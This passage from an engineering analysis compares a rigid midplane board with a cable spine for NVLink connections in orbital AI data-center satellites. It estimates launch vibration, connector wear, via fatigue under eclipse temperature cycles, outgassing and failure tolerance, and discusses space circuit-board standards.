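| Worked example | 0.1 | 12.5 | 38 | 0.93 mm |
| NASA's general level, 22.7 kg or less | 0.16 | 15.9 | 48 | 1.2 mm |

NASA's weight rule gives a level of 0.1 g²/Hz for a 36-kilogram unit, which is about the weight of one tray in the ground rack. That level is probably too severe for the complete computer, and the 0.02 row is a better guide.

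The amplification of 10 is an assumption. Friction in the connectors and tray rails absorbs energy and could lower it. An amplification of 5 would reduce the result of the worked example to 8.9 g rms. Tests can also be harsher than flight. NASA's *Random Vibration Testing* warns that a rigid test fixture can severely overtest hardware at the hardware's resonances, and allows a lower input at those frequencies if flight data or analysis justifies it.

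### Heavy trays on both faces

The weight of the trays could affect the board's vibration more than the board's own weight. Without connectors, the compact 7.7-millimeter board considered earlier would have a natural frequency of roughly 80 Hz if a frame supported all four edges. This estimate uses the standard formula for a flat plate and the stiffness of typical glass laminate. The orbital version's 27 trays might weigh about 16 kilograms each, or 430 kilograms in total. If the board had to carry even a tenth of that, its natural frequency would fall to about 26 Hz. SpaceX recommends at least 35 Hz for a satellite's secondary structure so that it doesn't resonate with the rocket.

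The connectors can't hold the trays in place either. For payloads over 1,800 kilograms, SpaceX's Falcon guide allows for 6 g along the rocket's axis. If that acceleration pulls a 16-kilogram tray away from the board, the force is about 940 newtons, which is about what it takes to push a tray into the Blackwell rack. Pulling one out probably takes less. Vibration adds to this steady load, so every tray needs a lock that transfers the force to the frame.

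Keeping the trays in their connectors during launch is slightly harder with a midplane than with a cable spine. With all 27 trays on one side, as in the ground rack, a designer could point the computer so that the rocket's thrust presses every tray into its connectors. With trays on both faces, the same thrust would pull one set out. Turning the computer sideways avoids this, because the trays would then be pulled only by the load across the rocket, which the Falcon guide lists as just 2 g for heavy payloads.

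Stiffeners, such as metal ribs or a rigid frame, raise the board's natural frequency. Raising it from 100 to 200 Hz in the worked example increases the response to 17.7 g rms but reduces the peak movement from 0.93 to 0.33 millimeters. This usually helps a board without chips, because bending does more harm than acceleration. But connectors cover most of both faces, so ribs would have to fit between them or around the edge.

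Trays locked firmly in place would stiffen the board. A force of 6,000 pounds, or about 27,000 newtons, pushes the Blackwell rack's connectors together. If Kessel's board and its connectors weighed 15 kilograms, the 17 g peak in the table would push on them with 2,500 newtons, less than a tenth of that. Friction in the contacts could therefore hold the board almost still between two rows of locked trays, provided the load spread evenly. The movements in the table would then be overestimates, and the greater danger would be trays moving by different amounts.

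### Whether the cables would move and loosen

SpaceX evidently considers loose wiring a risk. Its Falcon guide allows only non-removable cable ties in flight and requires customers to include them in vibration tests. A wire that isn't tied down can rub through its insulation or bend repeatedly where it enters a connector until it breaks.

NASA's standard gives a reason to doubt that a board would withstand launch better. It lists wiring harnesses among hardware that normally doesn't respond much to noise and random vibration. For such hardware, it relies on a test with a slow sweep through low frequencies, typically 5 to 50 Hz. Spacecraft have also flown with bundles of cable for decades, so engineers know how to restrain them.

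The cables are fairly safe because each one is so light. The spine weighs 32 kilograms including its connectors, so the cables average at most about 6 grams each. At 12.5 g rms, a cable pulls on its supports with less than 1 newton, while an unlocked 16-kilogram tray would pull with nearly 2,000. The cables also sit in four cartridges instead of hanging free. For a launch, Nvidia could clamp them at more points or fill the cartridges with foam, which would add a little mass.

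NVLink cable is more delicate than ordinary spacecraft wiring because the signals on the two conductors of a pair must arrive at almost the same time. A crushed or sharply bent cable could pass a simple continuity test and still cause data errors. But launch forces this small are unlikely to crush a supported cable. Packing the cartridge at the factory is more likely to do that damage.

### What a board holds in place

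The traces inside a board are held in place, so they can't rub against anything, and bending stretches them very little. If the middle of the compact board moved 0.93 millimeters, as in the worked example, the copper near its surface would stretch by less than 0.02 percent. Copper can stretch several times that much without permanent damage, so launch is unlikely to break a sound trace or via. But vibration could turn a hidden manufacturing fault, such as a hole with thin or cracked plating, into an open circuit.

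Vibration often strains the solder joints under large chips on ordinary circuit boards, because the chips stay flat when the board bends. A passive midplane has no large chips, so it also avoids this problem. The compute and switch trays do have them, but so would the trays of a rack with cables.

The board has as many joints as the cable spine, however. The spine has 20,736 places where a wire joins a connector, and the board has the same number of signal holes, each with a press-fit pin in it if Kessel uses that kind of connector. A press-fit pin is a sturdy joint with no flexible wire pulling on it. This is an advantage for the board, but how much it helps depends on how often the wire joints in a well-supported cartridge would fail, and nobody has published that rate.

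### Wear in the connectors

Both designs keep the contacts that let a technician remove a tray. Every NVLink conductor passes through one such contact at the compute tray and another at the switch tray, so each design has more than 20,000 contacts. In each contact, a small metal spring presses against a pin or blade.

If the two surfaces slide back and forth by even a few hundredths of a millimeter, they wear, which engineers call fretting. Contacts in fast connectors usually have a thin layer of gold over nickel. Once the gold wears through, the metal beneath it oxidizes in air, and the debris can keep the surfaces apart. This raises the contact's resistance or interrupts the connection intermittently.

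A launch is short but includes many vibration cycles. At 100 Hz, one minute of vibration in each of three directions is 18,000 cycles, although the contacts won't slide equally in every direction. NASA's standard mainly assumes that the same hardware is both tested and flown, so its contacts are already worn at launch. They may also have time to oxidize, since SpaceX's Falcon guide plans for about three weeks of preparation in air with 30 to 65 percent humidity.

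Cables have an advantage during launch because they flex. A cable's connector can sit in a mount that lets it move a fraction of a millimeter with its tray while the wires behind it bend, so the contacts move together instead of sliding against each other. A midplane fixes all its connectors to one rigid board. If a tray shifts by 0.1 millimeters within its lock, its contacts have to absorb the movement, and some of the force passes through the board to the neighboring trays. A cable cartridge with fixed connectors would lose most of this advantage.

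SpaceX could reduce the wear with locks that clamp each tray tightly instead of just stopping it from sliding out. It could also mount the whole computer on isolators, springy supports that filter out much of the vibration. SpaceX's Falcon guide requires at least four isolators for each isolated assembly inside a payload, with all-metal parts that hold if the springy material fails. Isolators would help either design, and the better they worked, the less the choice between cables and a board would matter for launch.

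Brief interruptions during ascent may not matter, because SpaceX allows customers to launch a payload switched off. If the computer were running, a contact that opened for one microsecond would lose 112,000 symbols at NVLink's speed. The contacts must still work well after launch. If a tray ends up slightly farther from the board, its contacts may still conduct, but a gap in the connector's shielding reflects part of a 56 GHz signal. NASA's standard requires functional tests before and after vibration. For this computer, a useful test would run every link at full speed both times and compare the error rates.

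Repairing a fault found in such a test would be harder with a board, because replacing a midplane means unplugging every tray. After a repair, NASA requires another vibration test in at least one direction, and possibly in all three if the disassembly was extensive. This retesting would wear the contacts further.

### Evidence from vibration tests

Rigid boards already work in harsh conditions. VPX is a family of rugged computers used in places such as military aircraft, and a related standard, SpaceVPX, covers spacecraft. VPX circuit cards plug into a rigid backplane, and in many versions wedge-shaped locks clamp the edges of each card to the chassis. VITA 47, the environmental standard for these cards, includes a vibration class with 0.1 g²/Hz over much of its range, the same density as in the worked example. Connector makers sell VPX connectors with extra contact points for severe vibration,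 which suggests that they consider fretting a problem.

VPX systems, which use rigid boards with separable connectors, can survive strong vibration, but Kessel's trays would be much heavier. A large VPX card, about 23 centimeters tall, typically weighs a kilogram or two, while an orbital tray would weigh perhaps 16 kilograms. VPX links also run well below NVLink's speed, so they better tolerate small changes in a connector's contacts.

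The published accounts of Kessel report no vibration test of its board. For Kyber Galaxy, TechSpot lists radiation tolerance, recovery from radiation-induced errors and low-outgassing materials among the changes for orbit, but no vibration results. SpaceX and Nvidia may have tested a board privately, and they will almost certainly do so before a launch. A successful test would show only that the board is strong enough. To show that it is better than cables, they would also have to shake a cabled version with the same trays and locks, and compare the link errors in the two versions.

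On the available evidence, the board withstands launch modestly better between the connectors, and cables may do better at the connectors. The quality of the tray locks probably matters more than either advantage. Withstanding launch is therefore a weak reason to choose an 84-layer board, especially since a cable spine with extra clamps would be much easier to make.

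## Vacuum, temperature changes and the absence of repair

After a launch that shakes it for minutes, the computer has to work for years in orbit, where nobody can repair it. SpaceX designs its Starlink satellites to last about five years, and Forrester's *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* expects data center satellites to have similarly short lives. During that time, heating and cooling are the main physical threat to a midplane, because they stretch the copper in its vias. The number of temperature cycles depends on the orbit.

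### Day and night in Starmind's orbits

A satellite at an altitude of 600 kilometers circles Earth in 97 minutes, or about 15 times a day. In most low orbits, it passes through Earth's shadow for up to 35 minutes on each lap, which adds up to about 27,000 cycles of sunlight and shadow in five years.

SpaceX plans to avoid most of these temperature changes. On *Starmind*, its page about the satellites, it promises "continuous solar power" in a sun-synchronous orbit, whose plane turns through the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. The picture caption in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) specifies a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. In its technical filing, SpaceX also asked for orbits inclined 30 degrees to the equator, where satellites would cross Earth's shadow on every lap.

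Because Earth's axis is tilted, even a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit for about three months around one solstice, with each eclipse lasting up to 21 minutes. That makes about 1,400 eclipses a year, or 7,000 in five years. Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh* gives more than 99 percent sunlight for the sun-synchronous satellites, but the geometry allows only about 96 percent at 600 kilometers. Reaching 99 percent would require an altitude of roughly 1,100 kilometers. The original application covered altitudes up to 2,000 kilometers (FCC, 2026), but the license allows only up to 1,002, according to Canales (2026) in *Starmind*.

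The first satellites will probably fly low, where eclipses are longest. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the FCC, the US communications regulator, accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two altitude bands below 600 kilometers. Notebookcheck expects AI1, the first Starmind design, to operate at about that height.

The board's temperature during an eclipse depends on how SpaceX runs the computer. AI1 supplies 120 kilowatts on average for computing, so running at that level through a 21-minute eclipse would take a 42-kilowatt-hour battery. Without one, the GPUs have to slow down or stop. If they stopped while coolant kept flowing through radiators sized for 120 kilowatts, half a tonne of equipment could cool by 50 °C in about three minutes. So a liquid loop keeps the temperature steady only if the satellite can slow the pumps or bypass the radiators.

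The board would cool more slowly than the trays if no coolant runs through it. With good temperature control, the board's temperature might change by 20 °C during an eclipse. A change of 50 °C would suggest poor control, and 100 °C is likely only if the satellite shuts down completely and has no heaters.

### How temperature changes crack a via

Copper expands by about 17 parts per million for each degree Celsius. The glass cloth holds a laminate to a similar rate along the board, but does little to restrain the resin through the thickness. Megtron 6, the laminate in OKI's 124-layer test board, expands by about 45 parts per million per degree in that direction. The difference stretches the copper wall of a via when the board warms:

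strain = (laminate expansion − copper expansion) × temperature change

A temperature change of 50 °C produces a strain of 28 × 50 = 1,400 parts per million, or 0.14 percent. In a board 7.7 millimeters thick, the laminate would grow by 17 micrometers and the copper, if it could expand freely, by 6.5 micrometers. Repeated stretching can eventually crack the copper, as repeated bending breaks a paper clip.

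The strain hardly depends on the board's thickness. A 2-millimeter board expands less than a thicker one, but its vias are shorter in the same proportion. Thicker boards are more prone to damage mainly because the plating is thin in the middle of a deep hole, where the strain concentrates.

IPC, the trade association behind most circuit board standards, published a fatigue model for plated holes in its 1988 technical report TR-579, after a large comparison of test boards. The table applies the model to Megtron 6's expansion, with typical values for plated copper (30 percent ductility and a strength of 275 megapascals). It assumes the strain at the weakest point of a sound hole is twice the average. M10's expansion is unpublished.

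| Temperature change | Average strain | Predicted cycles to failure | Time at 15 cycles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.06% | Over 100 million | No practical limit |
| 50 °C | 0.14% | 380,000 | 70 years |
| 100 °C | 0.28% | 9,000 | 1.6 years |
| 155 °C | 0.43% | 2,000 | 4 months |
| 180 °C | 0.50% | 1,300 | 3 months |

Doubling the temperature change from 50 to 100 °C cuts a via's life to about a fortieth, so limiting the temperature change matters much more than avoiding every eclipse. Even if the board's temperature changed by 50 °C in each of the 7,000 eclipses in a dawn-dusk orbit, a sound via would use up only 2 percent of its life. The model is approximate, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of several.

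If thin or rough plating raised the local strain in a via to five times the average, the same 50 °C change would break that via after about 4,000 cycles, in the satellite's third year. Kessel's board has 20,736 signal holes, so a few such flaws per board are plausible, and the flawed vias could pass every electrical test before launch.

If Kessel's connectors have press-fit pins, the midplane can avoid the soldering oven that an ordinary circuit board goes through. The oven reaches around 250 °C, where the resin softens and expands several times more per degree than it does when cooler.

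Cables don't have this weakness, because no thick slab of resin pulls on their wires. They also tolerate expansion along the rack better. Aluminum expands by about 23 parts per million per degree and a board by about 15. If an aluminum frame held the trays beside a 540-millimeter board, a temperature change of 50 °C would create a 0.2-millimeter difference between the frame's expansion and the board's. The connectors at the top and bottom would each absorb about 0.1 millimeters, enough movement to wear their contacts. Cable connectors in floating mounts could move with the trays. SpaceX could reduce the problem by using a frame that expands at the same rate as the board.

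### Outgassing

Plastics and resins release water, solvents and small molecules in a vacuum, which engineers call outgassing. Some of this material condenses on cooler surfaces, where it can cloud the optics of a laser link or darken a solar panel. TechSpot reports low-outgassing materials for Kyber Galaxy, which suggests that the computer will be exposed to vacuum instead of sitting in a pressurized box.

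The usual screening test for outgassing is ASTM E595. A laboratory heats a small sample to 125 °C in a vacuum for 24 hours, with a collector plate at 25 °C nearby. Customarily, the sample may lose up to 1 percent of its original mass, and the material that condenses on the plate may amount to up to 0.1 percent of that original mass. The compact midplane contains about 3.4 kilograms of laminate, so at both limits it would lose about 34 grams under these conditions and deposit about 3.4 grams.

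Most cured laminates pass. Epoxy and polyimide boards typically lose a few tenths of a percent of their mass, largely water, and leave very little on the plate. Water increases signal loss, so makers of low-loss laminates choose resins that absorb little of it. Those laminates should therefore do at least as well, though M10 will still need its own test.

Good cable insulation passes too. Fluoropolymers such as PTFE, long used in spacecraft wiring, typically lose less than 0.1 percent of their mass. In a data center cable, however, PVC jackets often fail, and the tapes, adhesives and molded plastic parts each need checking. Some high-speed cables also have insulation full of sealed gas bubbles, which could swell in a vacuum and change the cable's impedance. A cable spine for orbit would therefore probably need different materials from the one on the ground, but suppliers already make suitable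 cable. The board has the advantage of fewer materials to test.

Water leaves the board slowly because the continuous copper layers block it. If the board heats quickly while damp, the vapor can push the layers apart. The factory can prevent this by baking the board and keeping it dry until launch. Drying also slightly reduces signal loss.

Vacuum helps the connectors because the metal under worn gold plating can't oxidize without oxygen. Contacts that wear in orbit should therefore stay cleaner than those in a data center.

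### How heat leaves the board

A board in vacuum has no air to cool it, but a passive one produces little heat. A differential pair driven at up to 0.4 volts carries just under a milliwatt in each direction, assuming a typical impedance of 100 ohms. All 5,184 pairs together carry about 9 watts, so the board can't absorb more than that. The links use roughly 10 kilowatts, which turns into heat in the chips at each end.

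The ground layers can carry the 9 watts to the edges of the board. If together they equal half a millimeter of solid copper and a cooled frame clamps the two long edges, the middle of a compact board would be about 5 °C warmer than its edges. The heat then passes from the frame into the liquid loop, and the radiators emit it as infrared light, as GeekRadar describes for the whole computer. The trays can also warm the board through their connectors. On the ground, NVIDIA allows coolant to enter the Rubin rack at 45 °C, and a board next to trays at that temperature would become somewhat warmer than that.

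Adding the main power supply to the board would change this. Ten thick copper layers for the supply and ten for the return, carrying 2,400 amperes at 50 volts, would produce about 200 watts of heat, enough to make the middle of the board about 45 °C warmer than the edges. Moving air could remove part of that heat on Earth, but in orbit SpaceX would need either a cold plate on a board whose faces are already full of connectors or a higher supply voltage.

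### Radiation

A fast particle can flip a stored bit when it passes through a chip. Copper traces and cables store no bits, so this risk lies in the GPUs, CPUs and switch chips and is nearly the same for both designs.

NVLink makes a GPU reset more disruptive, because a model spread over 72 GPUs may have to stop when any one of them resets. If each GPU needed a reset every 72 days on average, the group would be interrupted about once a day, a rate that a midplane can't lower. Nvidia designed Kyber Galaxy to recover from such errors but has published no interruption rate.

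### Failures without repair

On Earth, a technician can swap a tray in minutes, though a cable cartridge takes more effort. In orbit, SpaceX can replace only the whole satellite. SpaceX states in its filing that the satellites "do not conduct proximity operations", which rules out docking its own repair craft with them. At the end of a satellite's life, SpaceX plans to let it burn up in the atmosphere or move it to a disposal orbit.

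The company already duplicates other critical parts. Quartz (2026) reports that AI1's radiator has redundant pumping loops, and the company promises redundant propulsion in the filing. A second midplane is hardly possible, because every tray would need another set of connectors and every GPU another set of links. Any redundancy has to come from how the links are arranged.

Each GPU has two pairs to each of 36 switch chips, so there are 36 routes between any two GPUs. The next table shows what could remain after different failures if Nvidia's software can route around them.

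| Part that fails | Direct effect | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | One GPU's link to one switch chip drops to half speed | 35 full links for that GPU, or 97% of its bandwidth |
| One switch chip | Every GPU loses one link | 97% of the bandwidth |
| One switch tray | Every GPU loses four links | 89% of the bandwidth |
| One compute tray | Four GPUs stop | 68 connected GPUs |
| One cable cartridge, if it serves one GPU in each compute tray | 18 GPUs lose NVLink | 54 connected GPUs |
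| The whole midplane | All GPUs lose NVLink | 72 separate GPUs, if they still have power |

If one pair in a link fails, it may be better to switch off the whole link. A large message is split across 36 links, so if one runs at half speed, the whole message takes twice as long unless the GPU gives that link less data. Sending the message over only the other 35 links takes less than 3 percent longer than using all 36 at full speed.

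Spare pairs in the board would help only if the chips had spare transmitters and receivers to connect to them. Rubin uses all 72 pairs at each GPU, so SpaceX could not add working spares by changing the board alone. Nvidia would also have to add spare lanes to the chips.

Some failures are likely with either design. At the illustrative rate used earlier for the cable spine, one failure per 10,000 pairs each year, a satellite would lose an average of 2.6 pairs in five years, and 93 percent of satellites would lose at least one. If three failures each made a different switch chip unusable for all 72 GPUs, the computer would still keep 92 percent of its NVLink bandwidth. A circuit board without defects might have a much lower failure rate because it has no wire joints, but its connectors could wear more.

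The stronger objection to the board is that one fault could affect many links at once, for example if layers separated over a large area or power shorted to ground. A similar fault in a cable cartridge would probably stay within that cartridge. But if a midplane and a cartridge were equally likely to fail completely, the average loss would be the same. A 1 percent risk to all 72 GPUs and a 1 percent risk to each of four groups of 18 both mean losing 0.72 GPUs per satellite on average. That average matters most for a fleet of thousands, while four independent cartridges are safer for a single expensive satellite.

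The satellite might still be useful if the midplane failed, because each GPU has enough memory to run many smaller models on its own. Each GPU would still need power, cooling and a connection to the satellite's laser links, so keeping those off the midplane would limit the damage. This is another argument against running the main power through the board.

### Rules for circuit boards in space

NVIDIA calls Kyber Galaxy "space-qualified", a term with no single meaning. The European Space Agency (ESA) uses the standard ECSS-Q-ST-70-60C, under which a factory qualifies to make a particular kind of board. The standard covers rigid boards, flexible boards, combinations of the two, boards with very small laser-drilled vias, and radio-frequency boards. To qualify, a factory makes samples, heats them repeatedly, measures their insulation, and cuts through plated holes to inspect the copper under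 a microscope. A companion standard, ECSS-Q-ST-70-12C, sets the design rules.

An 84-layer midplane is a familiar type of board, a rigid multilayer, but it is probably far outside what any factory has qualified for space. Spacecraft boards typically have a few dozen layers at most and use well-known epoxy or polyimide laminates. Kessel's board would add a new laminate, unusually deep holes and back-drilling from both faces. Approval to make a 20-layer board is little evidence that a factory can produce these features reliably, so ESA would expect a separate test program.

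IPC-6012 is IPC's general standard for rigid boards. Its Class 3, for equipment that has to keep working, requires an average of 25 micrometers of copper in a plated hole and at least 25 micrometers of pad around the hole on inner layers. The standard's addendum for space and military aircraft is stricter, but even the Class 3 pad rule cuts the allowed misalignment from 100 micrometers to 75 for a 0.3-millimeter hole in a 0.5-millimeter pad. On a board 540 millimeters tall, the layers' scale would then have to be right to within 0.028 percent instead of 0.037, which would lower the yield.

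Both sets of rules rely heavily on small test strips from the edge of the production panel, which rarely reveal uncommon flaws in a board with so many holes. If one hole in 10,000 is flawed, a midplane has two flawed signal holes on average, but a ten-hole strip has only a 0.1 percent chance of containing one.

Heating and cooling every finished board would find more of them. In the fatigue model, about 600 cycles with a temperature change of 100 °C would break a via with five times the average strain and use up only 7 percent of a sound via's life. At an hour per cycle, the test would take 25 days per batch. SpaceX isn't bound by ESA's rules on its own satellites and could choose a shorter test. For the first few satellites, though, 25 days is short compared with the months SpaceX would already have waited for the board.
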